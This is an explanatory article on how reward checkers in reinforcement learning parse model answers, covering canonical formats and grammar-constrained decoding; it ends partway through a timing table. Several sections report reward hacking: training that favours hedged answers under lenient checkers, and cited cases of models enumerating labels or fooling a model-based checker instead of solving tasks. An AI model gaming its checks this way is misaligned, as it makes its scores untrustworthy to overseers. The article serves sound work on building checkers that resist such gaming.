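# Strict Output Formats and Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Reward Checkers

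## Why does it matter how a reward checker reads an answer?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A language model's output can be scored by a person, another model, or an ordinary program that compares it with a known result. When a program does the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits tasks whose right answers are easy to store and check, such as mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, call it the dominant paradigm for scaling the reasoning abilities of language models.

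A reward checker is a program that scores a language model's answers. The model often writes pages of working with the answer somewhere near the end, and the checker must read this text before it can score it. If the checker misreads the text, it can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

### Finding, converting and comparing

Math checkers commonly work in three steps. Hugging Face's open-source *Math-Verify* finds the answer in the model's output, converts it into an object in SymPy (a Python library for algebra), and compares it with the stored reference answer. *Omni-R1* (2026) describes a similar checker for a model that reasons over images and text. It looks for a marker such as "Final Answer:", strips spacing, punctuation and stock phrases, and then tries numeric, symbolic and textual comparison in order of reliability. A separate format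 reward depends only on whether the output is well formed.

The designer has a decision to make at each step. Suppose a model must work out the length, in metres, of each piece when someone cuts a three-metre rope into four equal pieces. The reference answer is 3/4, and the likely mistake is to divide the wrong way round and get 4/3. The prompt requires the answer in a box, meaning inside the `\boxed{}` command of LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics.

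A lenient reward checker guesses the meaning of unexpected output, while a strict one accepts only output that matches a stated definition. The definition used here is exactly one box containing only a whole number, a slash and another whole number.

| The response contains | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{0.75}` | Accepts, if it compares values | Rejects a right answer |
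| `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}}` | Accepts, if it understands LaTeX | Rejects a right answer |
| `\boxed{3/4 or 4/3}` | Depends on which number it picks | Rejects |
| `\boxed{4/3}`, later `\boxed{3/4}` | Depends on which box it picks | Rejects |

A model that writes 0.75 has solved the task, but real checkers reject answers of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem with the reference answer 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but an exact-match checker marked it wrong. *TinyV* (2025) lists formatting and notation differences among the most common causes of such rejections. The reward parser that PyTorch documents for its reinforcement-learning library compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed, and otherwise compares plain strings after stripping spaces. The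 same 0.75 could therefore earn the reward on one computer and miss it on another.

Comparing values fixes this but requires more guesses. Math-Verify reads 10% as 0.1 and 10 cm as 10, and it counts 0.333333 as equal to 1/3 within a set precision. A checker that drops units this way would accept "3/4 cm" in the rope task, even though that answer is wrong by a factor of 100.

If the model writes a LaTeX fraction properly, its value is clear and the checker only has to parse the notation. Math-Verify also repairs malformed LaTeX, turning `frac13` into 1/3. This repair is safe enough with two digits, but `frac134` could mean either 1/34 or 13/4, and nothing in the string shows which. Hugging Face recommends turning the repair off when the checker supplies a training reward, so that the model has to produce valid LaTeX.

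A model that writes "3/4 or 4/3" has not answered, because it has listed the right result next to the likely mistake. A reader that takes the first number accepts this response, and one that takes the last number rejects it. A reader that searches the box for the reference answer accepts it in either order. The strict reader rejects it because its definition does not allow the word "or".

Two boxes in one response cause the same trouble one step earlier, when the checker looks for the answer. Math-Verify tries matches of equal priority from last to first and returns the first one that converts successfully. If the correct answer is 3/4, a response that boxes 4/3 and then 3/4 passes, while the reverse order fails. If the last box is unreadable, Math-Verify uses the earlier one. Taking the last box relies on a reasonable guess about how people correct themselves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026)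 avoids guessing in a synthetic test task by counting an output as valid only if it has exactly one "Final answer:" field, on the last non-empty line, containing twelve digits that are each 1 or 2.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports accuracies of 18.55%, 78.15% and 96.35% from three checkers applied to the same outputs. The outputs came from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on 500 mathematics problems. The checker with the lowest figure looked only for the "Answer:" line requested in the prompt, which the model often left out because it had learnt in training to box its answers. Strictness alone is a poor solution because a strict checker will reject many correct answers from a model trained to use a different format.

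### Postel's principle and the case against it

Network engineers faced this choice long before language models existed. Programs on the Internet exchange messages in agreed formats, called protocols, and different people write the programs at either end. Jon Postel, who edited several of the early protocol specifications, advised those people to be careful in sending and forgiving in receiving. RFC 1122, the IETF's *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (1989), states this robustness principle as: "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send". (The IETF is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the Internet's technical standards, and RFCs are the numbered documents in which it publishes them.)

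The reasons in RFC 1122 are mostly about surviving bad input. Every conceivable combination of errors will eventually arrive in some packet, and unprepared software may then fail in chaotic ways. Programmers should assume that the network is full of malevolent senders. They should also expect change, so if a specification lists four error codes, the software must not break when a fifth appears. RFC 760, published in 1980 and quoted at length in the blog post *The Harmful Consequences of Postel's Maxim*, gives an older reason. It tries to be explicit but acknowledges that readers might interpret it differently, and programs by different people still have to work together.

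Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, blamed misreadings of this advice for much of the Internet's insecurity. They note that every receiving program has to solve a recognition problem: deciding whether an input belongs to the set of valid or expected messages. Programmers rarely write a complete recogniser for that set. Instead, they scatter checks through the code, which together accept a set of inputs that nobody has written down. Attackers look for differences between that set and the one the programmer intended. For sufficiently complex formats, the recognition problem is undecidable, so no program can classify every input correctly.

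Their point about ambiguity applies most directly to answer checking. Whether a damaged message still has a clear meaning depends on what other messages the protocol allows, so no one can establish this by inspecting the message alone. For example, the string `frac134` could mean either 1/34 or 13/4. RFC 1122's own example of tolerance, the unknown fifth error code, avoids this problem because the code sits in a fixed-length field and doesn't affect how the program reads the rest of the message.

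*The Postel Principle Patch* proposes a replacement rule, written as a code edit that changes "liberal" to "definite": be definite about what you accept. Designers should treat valid inputs as a formal language, generate the recogniser from its grammar, and keep the format simple enough for a weak parser to handle. The year before, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) had argued in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that the older rule helps programs interoperate but makes parser behaviour less consistent, since two lenient programs may interpret the same message differently. They also supplied two terms that fit reward checkers well. A sound parser accepts only strings in its language, and a complete parser accepts all of them.

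The evidence is mixed on whether Postel meant what his critics attacked. Levine (2019), in *The Postel Principle*, a message to a mailing list on Internet history, wrote that he had always taken the principle to mean tolerance where a specification was ambiguous, not a duty to work around other people's bugs. Levine (2024), in *OT*, credited this reading to people who had known Postel, and pointed out that the advice in RFC 1122 is to prepare for garbage in order to reject it. The evidence for the critics' reading is at least as good. Haverty (2019), in *The Postel Principle*, recalled arguing with Postel several times, when both sat on the Internet's architecture board, that engineers should fix bugs instead of hiding them behind tolerance, but he lost the argument. RFC 760's instruction that receivers not object to technical errors where the meaning is still clear also covers more than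 ambiguous specifications.

Even on the generous reading, the principle requires tolerance only where the meaning is clear. It would allow 0.75 in the rope task, but it doesn't justify rewarding "3/4 or 4/3".

The Internet Architecture Board revisited the robustness principle in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) keep the parts of the principle that protect software against defects and attacks, but hold that tolerating unexpected input is no longer best practice in all scenarios. They argue that when receivers accept a faulty message, senders have no reason to correct it, so the fault spreads and later programs must copy it to work. In one case involving TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, widely deployed servers dropped the connection whenever a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. Client developers had to arrange their messages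 to avoid the bug.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend active maintenance, in which designers and implementers repair the specification and the programs together. They also recommend treating conditions that the specification leaves undefined as fatal errors, so that someone notices the faults. They allow a protocol to express the same meaning in several ways, provided that the specification lists them and defines how to handle errors. By that standard, an answer format could accept both 0.75 and 3/4 and still be strict. They say the advice applies only where people can update the software in use. The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some in the IETF community doubted how widely the guidance applies.

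### What training does with a forgiving reader

The feedback cycle that takes years on the Internet, through the decisions of programmers, runs at every update in reinforcement learning. A common procedure samples several complete outputs, called rollouts, for the same task, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average from each score. The update then makes each rollout more or less likely in proportion to the difference. The designer's idea of a right answer affects this calculation only through the score.

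Suppose that of eight rollouts on the rope task, three box the correct answer, 3/4, four box 4/3, and one boxes "3/4 or 4/3". A checker that searches the box for the reference answer gives four of them a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.5. The hedged rollout scores 0.5 above average, and training reinforces it as much as the correct ones. A strict checker rewards only the three correct rollouts, so the average is 0.375 and the hedged rollout scores 0.375 below it. Over many similar tasks, the lenient checker favors hedging over committing to one answer. A model that commits and is right three times in seven receives 3/7 on average, while a model that lists both candidates receives 1 every time.

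False negatives have the opposite effect. If the checker wrongly rejects 0.75, the update lowers the probability of the whole rollout, including the correct division that produced the answer.

Helff and colleagues found this kind of selection in puzzles where a model must work out a general rule, for example that trains carrying red cars go east. The checker tested only whether the output sorted the given examples correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, stopped looking for the rule and listed a label for each train, while GPT-4o and other models without such training did not. The flaw was in what the checker tested rather than in how it parsed answers, but the training pressure is the same. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies the reasoning to defects in the checker's code, such as treating printed output as proof that a solution works, and proposes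 testing the checker on many awkward inputs before training starts.

A formatting trick may also be harder to train away than an ordinary wrong answer, because the same trick, such as listing two candidates or adding a second box, works on nearly any task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained a transformer of about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication, with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. At a fixed false-positive rate, training suppressed a wrong answer less when more prompts shared it, and did not suppress it at all when every prompt did. These results are only suggestive for formatting tricks, because they may not carry over to large models and because the numbers in a response that lists two candidates change from task to task.

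Models in training do not exploit every lenient checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a model learnt to fool a checker that was a fine-tuned language model, but found no such exploitation of a rule-based checker. In the 500 answers that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* examined, the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected some right ones. Conventional mathematics checkers may therefore reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. Hugging Face still guards against wrongly accepted answers in Math-Verify. When the task is to solve an inequality and the reference answer is an interval, Math-Verify by default rejects an inequality as the answer, because a model could otherwise learn to earn the reward by copying the question.

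Postel's argument for tolerating malformed input is weaker for reward checkers than it was for the Internet. His readers could not fix the programs that sent them data, but a team that trains a model usually controls the prompt, the checker and the software that generates the text. That control meets the condition that Thomson and Schinazi attach to their advice. Someone who evaluates other people's models has less control and therefore more reason to tolerate format errors.

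### One definition for writing and reading

The remedy extends the rule of Sassaman and colleagues to the sender. A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines exactly which strings a format allows. A schema describes the fields, types and values that a data object may contain, usually in a notation called JSON Schema. A language model generates text one short piece, or token, at a time. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, every token that would make a valid output impossible.

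The designer writes the answer format once, as a grammar or schema. The decoder, the software that picks the model's tokens, uses that definition to restrict what the model can write, and the checker uses it to parse the result. In the rope task, the decoder would prevent the model from putting a decimal point, a LaTeX command or the word "or" inside the box, and from opening a second box. The checker could then be strict without rejecting answers for their notation, because other notations would never reach it. The model could still write a wrong answer in the right format, such as 4/3, which only the comparison with the reference answer would catch.

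## What makes an output format unambiguous, and what makes it canonical?

A shared definition helps only if it specifies how to read every answer it allows. Three properties matter here, and a format can have any one without the others.

- A format is unambiguous if every permitted string has exactly one parse, so no two correct parsers can extract different values from it.
- A format is canonical if every value has exactly one permitted string, so everyone who means the same value writes the same text.
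- A field has one stated meaning if the designer has specified what its value stands for, including the unit and any convention for counting or ordering.

The format from the rope task (a whole number, a slash and another whole number) is unambiguous but not canonical. "6/8" can only mean six divided by eight, but the same length can also be written as 3/4 or 75/100.

A format can also have one string per value and still be ambiguous. If a format wrote every reduced fraction in the style of `frac134`, each fraction would have a single string, but some strings would stand for two fractions. For example, `frac134` could mean 1/34 or 13/4.

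Sometimes the ambiguity comes from the grammar's rules. If a rule defines an expression as either a number or two expressions joined by a minus sign, "8-3-2" has two parses. Subtracting from left to right gives 3, while subtracting 2 from 3 first gives 7. Designers can avoid this by writing the rule so that it always groups from the left. No program can determine, for every context-free grammar (a common class whose rules can nest like brackets), whether it is ambiguous. Many parser generators therefore accept only narrower kinds of grammar that guarantee a single parse. This is another reason to keep formats simple, as Sassaman and colleagues advise.

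A grammar cannot define what a field's value means. A field called "length" with the value 75 may have only one parse and one written form, but a checker that interprets the value as metres will get the wrong length if the model gave it in centimetres. In multiple-choice tasks, the meaning of the letter B depends on the order of the options, so software that shuffles them between rollouts must also update the reference letter.

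### Canonical encodings in practice

Digital signatures are a main reason people design canonical formats. A signing program computes a short fingerprint from the exact bytes of a message. Two encodings of the same data therefore have different fingerprints, and a signature for one fails on the other.

The International Telecommunication Union's *Information technology* (2002), better known as X.690, specifies how to turn data described in a notation called ASN.1 into bytes. Its Basic Encoding Rules (BER) let the sender choose between several encodings of many values. The stricter Distinguished Encoding Rules (DER) are canonical because they allow only one of those encodings for each value.

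| Value | What BER permits | What DER requires |
|---|---|---|
| The logical value "true" | Any non-zero byte (255 choices) | The byte with all eight bits set to 1 |
| The text "Jones" | One piece, or several, such as "Jon" and "es" | One piece |
| The length of a short text | One byte, or a longer form with more bytes than necessary | The fewest bytes possible |
| The binary number 0.75 | 3 × 2⁻², 6 × 2⁻³ and so on | 3 × 2⁻², because the multiplier must be odd |
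| An unordered collection | Any order | Ascending order of the encoded items |

BER is strict but not canonical, so ITU requires every receiver that claims to conform to BER to support all the alternatives it allows. DER instead requires the sender to sort collections and shorten numbers before transmitting them. ITU acknowledges that guaranteeing a single encoding for collections takes memory and processing time. A later edition from ISO/IEC (2021) keeps the DER restrictions under the same headings.

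ITU's definition of a canonical encoding is stricter than the one above. It requires a one-to-one mapping between encodings and values, so it excludes the shared string `frac134` as well as the duplicate 6/8. ITU also notes that the encodings are unambiguous only within a single ASN.1 type that sender and receiver have agreed on, and that the same bytes might mean something else under another type.

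JSON, the text format behind JSON Schema, leaves the writer even more freedom. It represents an object as named fields inside braces, such as `{"num":3,"den":4}`, and the same data can be written in many ways. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020, RFC 8785) defines a procedure for choosing one. It removes the whitespace between elements, sorts every object's fields by name but keeps lists in order, and writes each number and string in a fixed way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. The scheme also bars repeated field names and limits the precision of numbers, since JSON parsers can otherwise handle both differently.

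Under these rules, `{ "num": 3, "den": 4.0 }` becomes `{"den":4,"num":3}`. But `{"den":8,"num":6}` is already in canonical form and represents the same fraction. The scheme gives each piece of JSON data one string, but it has no rule that the two fields form a fraction. A format is canonical only relative to a definition of when two values are equal, and the designer of an answer format has to supply that definition.

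Rundgren and colleagues allow data to be sent in its original form. Each end converts its own copy to the canonical text before computing the fingerprint. A reward checker can likewise let the model write any permitted form, then convert the model's answer and the reference answer with the same code.

### Why a grammar cannot enforce lowest terms

Alternatively, the designer can try to write the canonical form into the grammar itself. The following grammar for rational numbers comes close:

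```
answer      ::= "0" | sign positive | sign positive "/" denominator
sign        ::= "" | "-"
positive    ::= [1-9] [0-9]*
denominator ::= [2-9] | [1-9] [0-9]+
```

A vertical bar separates alternatives, and square brackets give a range of characters. An asterisk allows any number of repetitions, including none, while a plus sign requires at least one.

This grammar is unambiguous, and its rules remove most duplicate spellings. Zero can appear only as 0, which excludes -0 and 0/5. No other number can start with 0, so 03/4 is invalid. The minus sign can appear only at the front, so the grammar allows -3/4 but not 3/-4. The denominator must be at least 2, which prevents division by zero and stops the model from writing 3 as 3/1. The only remaining duplicates are fractions not in lowest terms, such as 6/8.

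No regular grammar, including the one above, can exclude those. A grammar is regular if a machine with a finite number of states can check whether a string fits it. The machine reads the string from left to right, one character at a time, and its current state is its only memory of what it has read.

Suppose that such a machine accepted exactly the fractions in lowest terms, and consider what it does after reading 5 and after reading 7.

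1. If the machine has read 5 and the rest of the string is "/5", it must reject, because 5/5 is not in lowest terms.
2. If it has read 7 and the rest is again "/5", it must accept, because 7/5 is in lowest terms.
3. A machine in the same state after 5 as after 7 would treat "/5" identically in both cases, so it needs two different states.
4. The same holds for any two distinct primes p and q, since "/p" must fail after p and succeed after q.
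5. There are infinitely many primes, so the machine would need infinitely many states, which contradicts the assumption that it is finite.

DER can require an odd multiplier without this problem because its binary numbers have only powers of two as denominators. The only factor to look for is 2, which is present when the multiplier's last bit is 0.

Limiting the size of the numbers also avoids the contradiction, because the permitted fractions then form a finite list. The machine may still be very large. If numerators and denominators can have up to six digits, by the argument above it needs at least 78,498 states, one for each prime below a million.

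Context-free grammars are more powerful than regular ones, but they cannot enforce lowest terms either. Two numbers written only with ones, one with m digits and the other with n, share a factor exactly when m and n do. For example, 11 and 1111 share the factor 11. If the numerator has a prime number m of ones, the grammar must reject every denominator of ones whose length is a multiple of m and accept those of other lengths. A theorem of Rohit Parikh implies that, for any one context-free grammar, such patterns of lengths eventually repeat with a period that divides some fixed positive integer. Here the period is m, which can be any prime, and no positive integer is divisible by every prime, so no single grammar is enough.

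Ordinary code has to check whether a fraction is in lowest terms. After parsing the answer, the checker can compute the greatest common divisor of the numerator and denominator, which takes a few steps even for long numbers, and then either reject 6/8 or reduce it to 3/4. Rejection would penalise a correct calculation for how the answer is written. This is rarely justified, because the checker can compare fractions without reducing them. The fractions a/b and c/d are equal exactly when a × d = b × c. Lowest terms matter only if the checker compares text or the task asks for a reduced fraction.

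### Expressions without a computable canonical form

No such test of equality exists for general mathematical formulas. Daniel Richardson proved this in 1968 for expressions built from rational numbers, π, the natural logarithm of 2 and a variable x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. No program can decide, for every such expression E, whether E equals zero for all x, and MathWorld therefore describes the predicate "E=0" as "recursively undecidable".

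The sine function causes much of the difficulty. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, formulas with sines can encode whether an equation has whole-number solutions, and no program can decide that for every equation. *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions* (Laczkovich, 2003) shows that a related problem, whether a function f has a positive value anywhere, remains undecidable even without π. The absolute value turns this into a question about zero, because f(x) + |f(x)| is zero for every x exactly when f is never positive.

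This rules out a computable canonical form. Suppose a program could convert every expression into a canonical string, so that two expressions received the same string exactly when they were equal for all x. Comparing the strings for E and 0 would then decide whether E equals zero for all x. Richardson proved that question undecidable, so no such program exists. We can still define a canonical form, for example as the shortest equivalent expression with ties broken alphabetically, but we can't compute it in every case.

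People in computer algebra had long asked programs to "simplify" expressions without defining what that meant. In *On Canonical Forms and Simplification*, Caviness (1970) proposed canonical form as a well-defined alternative. Following Richardson, he showed that sufficiently rich classes of expressions have no canonical form. He also showed that a large subclass of these expressions does have one if a certain conjecture in number theory is true.

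A checker for general formulas must therefore sometimes guess or return no verdict. It can evaluate the model's formula and the reference formula at many values of x. One clear difference proves that the formulas are not equal, but formulas that agree at every tested value could still differ at others.

Many narrower classes do have canonical forms. A program can reduce any polynomial with rational coefficients to one by multiplying it out, collecting like terms and sorting them. The simplest answer types need even less work:

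| Answer type | Canonical rule | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | One capital letter from the list | Regular grammar |
| Integer | No plus sign, leading zeros or -0 | Regular grammar |
| Reduced fraction | Denominator of at least 2, minus sign only in front, no common factor | Grammar for the layout, code for the common factor |
| Set of option letters | Alphabetical order, no repeats | Regular grammar |
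| Finite set of integers of any size | Increasing order, no repeats | Grammar for the layout, code for the order |

Checking that integers of any size are sorted requires code, for the same reason that checking that a fraction is in lowest terms does. The ending ",7" must be accepted after 5 and rejected after 7, and a similar ending distinguishes every other pair of integers.

### Fields in any order

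The order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning, so a schema with k required fields normally allows all k! orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten fields. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) proved in *DConstrain* that a context-free grammar that permits every order can need to be exponentially large in k.

Suppose an object has the required fields a, b and c, which can appear in any order. If the model has written only a, an ending that supplies b and c completes the object. If it has written only b, the same ending leaves a missing. A finite machine that checks for missing fields therefore needs a different state for every possible set of fields already written. For k required fields, that means at least 2ᵏ states, which is 1,024 for ten fields and more than a million for twenty.

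The proof for context-free grammars reduces the problem to an earlier result. Cao and colleagues took a grammar for such objects, kept only the strings with exactly k fields, and deleted everything except the field names. This leaves all orderings of k symbols, and Ellul and colleagues showed in 2005 that every context-free grammar for that set has exponential size. The two steps enlarge a grammar only polynomially, so a small grammar for the original objects would produce a small grammar for the orderings, which is impossible.

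This limit applies to the size of the grammar, not to the work of checking one answer. A program can keep a checklist with one bit per field, tick off each field as it appears, and allow the closing brace only when the list is complete. Cao and colleagues' system, DConstrain, combines a compact grammar with such a checklist.

Engines that encode the whole schema as a finite-state machine or a context-free grammar often avoid the growth by fixing the order of fields. Cao and colleagues document this for earlier exact decoders for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. They also tested an optimised finite-state decoder with fields allowed in any order, giving it up to 180 seconds to prepare each schema from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which models must call software tools with the right arguments.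 It succeeded for 71.30% of the schemas with one model's token vocabulary and 85.81% with another's. On a second benchmark, ComplexFuncBench, the figures were 9.9% and 13.7%. DConstrain prepared every schema in both benchmarks.

A fixed key order gives a JSON object a canonical layout. If the format also fixes the whitespace and the spelling of each value, two objects with the same data are identical character by character. However, a fixed key order excludes some valid JSON. If "num" must come first, the decoder blocks `{"den":4,"num":3}`, even though the schema allows it and a JSON parser would extract the same data from it as from `{"num":3,"den":4}`. An engine that blocks outputs the schema permits is over-constrained.

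This restriction can lower accuracy. Cao and colleagues compared fixed and free order on 2,495 tasks from the Berkeley benchmark. They used two diffusion models. With free order, LLaDA2.2 got 81.60% of the tasks right, up from 72.71% with fixed order, and DiffusionGemma got 81.56% right, up from 37.27%. Every output matched its schema under both settings. Without constrained decoding, the corresponding change of prompt changed accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points, so the prompts do not explain the gains. The experiment did not include models that write from left to right, for which the effect could be smaller.

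A checker that parses the object before comparing its fields doesn't need a fixed field order, because it can look up each field by name. If another program needs identical text, it can sort the fields after the model has finished. Requiring alphabetical order during generation would be riskier, because the model would have to write the "answer" field before the "reasoning" field.

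## How does constrained decoding force a model to follow a grammar?

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Ordinary sampling turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would make a valid output impossible before the draw happens. A program called a grammar engine identifies these tokens by tracking the output's position in a grammar or schema.

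### One step of generation

Suppose the output must be a JSON object that contains one integer:

```
root    ::= "{\"answer\": " integer "}"
integer ::= "0" | "-"? [1-9] [0-9]*
```

The question mark makes the minus sign optional, and the backslashes allow quotation marks inside quoted text. The model has to say how many 25-centimetre pieces a three-metre rope yields, and it has written `{"answer": 1` so far. The next step runs as follows:

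1. The model scores every token.
2. The engine allows a token if the text so far, followed by that token, begins at least one valid output. The resulting list of allowed and blocked tokens is called a mask.
3. The decoder sets the score of every blocked token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero.
4. The decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and samples one token.
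5. The engine updates its position in the grammar, known as the parser state, to account for the new token.

Six tokens with invented scores are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Token | Score s | eˢ | Probability without the mask | Allowed? | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2` | 3 | 20.1 | 50.7% | Yes | 70.5% |
| `2}` | 2 | 7.4 | 18.7% | Yes | 25.9% |
| ` dozen` | 2 | 7.4 | 18.7% | No | 0 |
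| `.` | 1 | 2.7 | 6.9% | No | 0 |
| `}` | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5% | Yes | 3.5% |
| End of output | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5% | No | 0 |

Without the mask, the model would break the format at this step 28% of the time. The mask prevents this, but the model can still write `}` and give the answer 1, which is correctly formatted but wrong.

Yongmin Li, Yihong Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the allowed set formally. If x is the text so far and s(v) is the score of token v, the rule is:

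```
A(x)     = { v : x + v + y is a valid output for some text y }
P(v | x) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), summing over all u in A(x),  if v is in A(x)
P(v | x) = 0                                                     otherwise
```

The text y may be empty. The token that ends the output adds no text, so it needs its own rule. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines the rule so that the model may stop only when x is already a complete valid output. In the example, x is complete only after the closing brace.

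Within a single step, masking preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens. For example, token `2` is 2.7 times as likely as `2}` both before and after masking. However, masking can still change the relative probabilities of complete answers.

### Automata for flat and nested formats

To compute A(x), the engine needs a record of where the text stands in the grammar. For a regular format, such as the one above, a finite-state machine, also called a finite automaton, is enough. After the opening text, the example needs only five states:

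| What the machine has just read | Permitted next characters |
|---|---|
| The opening text, `{"answer": ` | A minus sign or any digit |
| A minus sign | 1 to 9 |
| The number 0 | `}` |
| A digit of any other number | Any digit or `}` |
| The closing brace | None, so the output must end |

To test a token, the engine runs its characters through the automaton from the current state. After `1`, the token `2}` passes because the automaton can read a digit and then a closing brace. The token `.` fails because the automaton can't read a period there. The automaton has finitely many states, so the engine can test every token from every state in advance and store the results as a mask for each state. During generation, it only needs to look up the mask for the current state.

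Finite automata cannot handle unlimited nesting. A JSON list may contain other lists to any depth, and a fixed number of states cannot record how many are open. A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack, a memory that adds and removes items only at the top. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) builds one small finite automaton for each grammar rule. When one rule refers to another, the engine puts the return position on the stack and removes it when the inner rule is complete.

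For example, after `[[3`, two lists are open. The token `]]` closes both, while `]]]` has one bracket too many. But `]]]` would be valid after `[[[3`, so the engine must check the stack as well as the current rule. Since the stack can grow indefinitely, no engine can store a separate mask for every possible stack.

Some grammars allow more than one reading of an unfinished text. XGrammar's original design keeps a stack for each reading and allows any token that fits at least one reading.

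### When tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

The token `2}` contains the end of a number and the closing brace of an object. Vocabularies contain many tokens like this, because developers build them from common character sequences, without reference to any particular grammar. Some engines first use a program called a lexer to divide the text into units such as numbers, strings and brackets. These tokens cause trouble for such engines, because a single token may finish one unit, contain several others and begin another.

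Shortcuts at this step produce wrong masks. According to Dong and colleagues, Outlines checked only the most recent unit when it handled grammars, so it could misjudge tokens that spanned several units. Another engine, Syncode, checks only the first two units in each token. Yongmin Li and colleagues report that this saves parsing time but lets some invalid tokens through.

A token can also end partway through a character, because many non-English characters take several bytes to store and a token may contain only some of those bytes. XGrammar's automaton therefore reads bytes, and *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) likewise defines the mask over bytes. Yongmin Li and colleagues traced some wrong rejections in their system to a borrowed lexer that assumed every character fits inside one token.

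A related problem arises where fixed text meets generated text. Suppose software inserts `{"answer": `, including the final space, and the model continues from there. If the vocabulary has a token for a space followed by 12, the model will usually have seen the number in that form during training. A number after a separate space token is less familiar, so the model's scores may be less reliable. Token healing removes the last token of the fixed text and requires the model's next tokens to reproduce the deleted characters. Here, it deletes the space and allows only tokens that start with a space and fit the grammar. The finished text still includes the space, but the model chooses how to divide the text into tokens.

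The same problem arises when software inserts fixed text during generation. The software may have to remove recent tokens and split the text into tokens again. XGrammar keeps earlier parser states so it can return to the matching position in the grammar.

### Dead ends and endless outputs

A dead end is a text that no continuation can make valid. If a schema allowed only the answers 10 and 25, an engine that only checked for digits would let the model write 17, and no later token could make the answer valid. The definition of A(x) prevents this because every allowed token must have a valid completion.

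For a finite automaton, the engine can delete every state that cannot lead to a valid ending. For a context-free grammar, it can delete rules that never finish, such as a list that must always contain another list. The vocabulary must also be able to spell every completion, which a token for each possible byte guarantees. Yongmin Li and colleagues explain that engines commonly assume a parser in a valid state can always finish, and do not check the rest of the output at each step.

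An output can avoid every dead end and still never finish. The integer rule above has no maximum length, so the model could keep adding digits. OpenAI's API guide *Structured outputs* describes a similar failure in JSON mode, an older setting that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. Without an instruction to write JSON, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. A designer can reduce the risk by limiting the number of digits and specifying the exact whitespace.

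### Outlines, XGrammar and Guidance

Exact engines should all produce the same mask for the same grammar. They differ mainly in how much they compute before generation begins.

Outlines does most of its work in advance. It converts a JSON schema into regular expressions, a compact notation for regular formats, and prepares masks for the possible states. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that this often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes for schemas with list-length limits or lists of permitted values in *JSONSchemaBench*, a benchmark built from about 10,000 real schemas. Length limits slow down a simple design because the automaton needs separate states for each permitted number of items.

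Before generation, XGrammar finds the tokens whose validity depends only on the position within the current rule, and stores whether each is valid at that position. During generation, it tests only the tokens, such as `]]]`, whose validity depends on the rest of the stack. For the general JSON grammar and the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, Dong and colleagues counted 1,134 of these stack-dependent tokens out of about 128,000. Checking in advance what can follow each rule cut this number to 120. With all of their optimisations, the average time to compute a mask fell from 65.8 to 0.018 milliseconds.

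XGrammar also prepares the mask on the CPU while the model computes its next scores on the GPU. It can do this because the mask depends only on tokens the model has already written. If the mask is ready before the scores, XGrammar adds almost no delay.

XGrammar 2 is designed for AI agents, whose available tools and schemas may change with every request. The original engine had to compile each new combination in full. The new version, described in *XGrammar-2* (Linzhang Li, Yixin Dong and colleagues, 2026), computes many masks only when generation first reaches the relevant state, and reuses them wherever the same piece of grammar appears again. It also stores long repetitions compactly, which avoids most of the extra states that length limits create. A new instruction called TagDispatch lets the model write freely until it produces a chosen tag, such as the name of a tool, and then applies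 the grammar for that tag.

XGrammar 2 also replaces the pushdown automaton with an Earley parser, which keeps a list of every partly completed rule that fits the text so far. Linzhang Li and colleagues made this change because the number of automaton states could grow exponentially for grammars that allow more than one reading of the same text.

Guidance's engine, llguidance, uses an Earley parser and computes masks during generation, so it needs very little preparation. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If no valid output can continue with `.`, the engine skips every token that starts with `.`.

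Guidance can also insert text when the grammar leaves only one option. In the example, the opening `{"answer": ` is fixed, so Guidance can add it without running the model separately for each token. This is called fast-forwarding, and it can make constrained generation faster than free generation.

### Compilation and generation times

Geng and colleagues published the following medians in January 2025. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one A100 GPU using llama.cpp, which also has its own grammar engine. They generated one output at a time, with medium-sized schemas from GitHub.

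| Engine | Compilation | Time to first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 s | 16.68 ms |
| Guidance | 0.01 s | 0.54 s | 7.57 ms |
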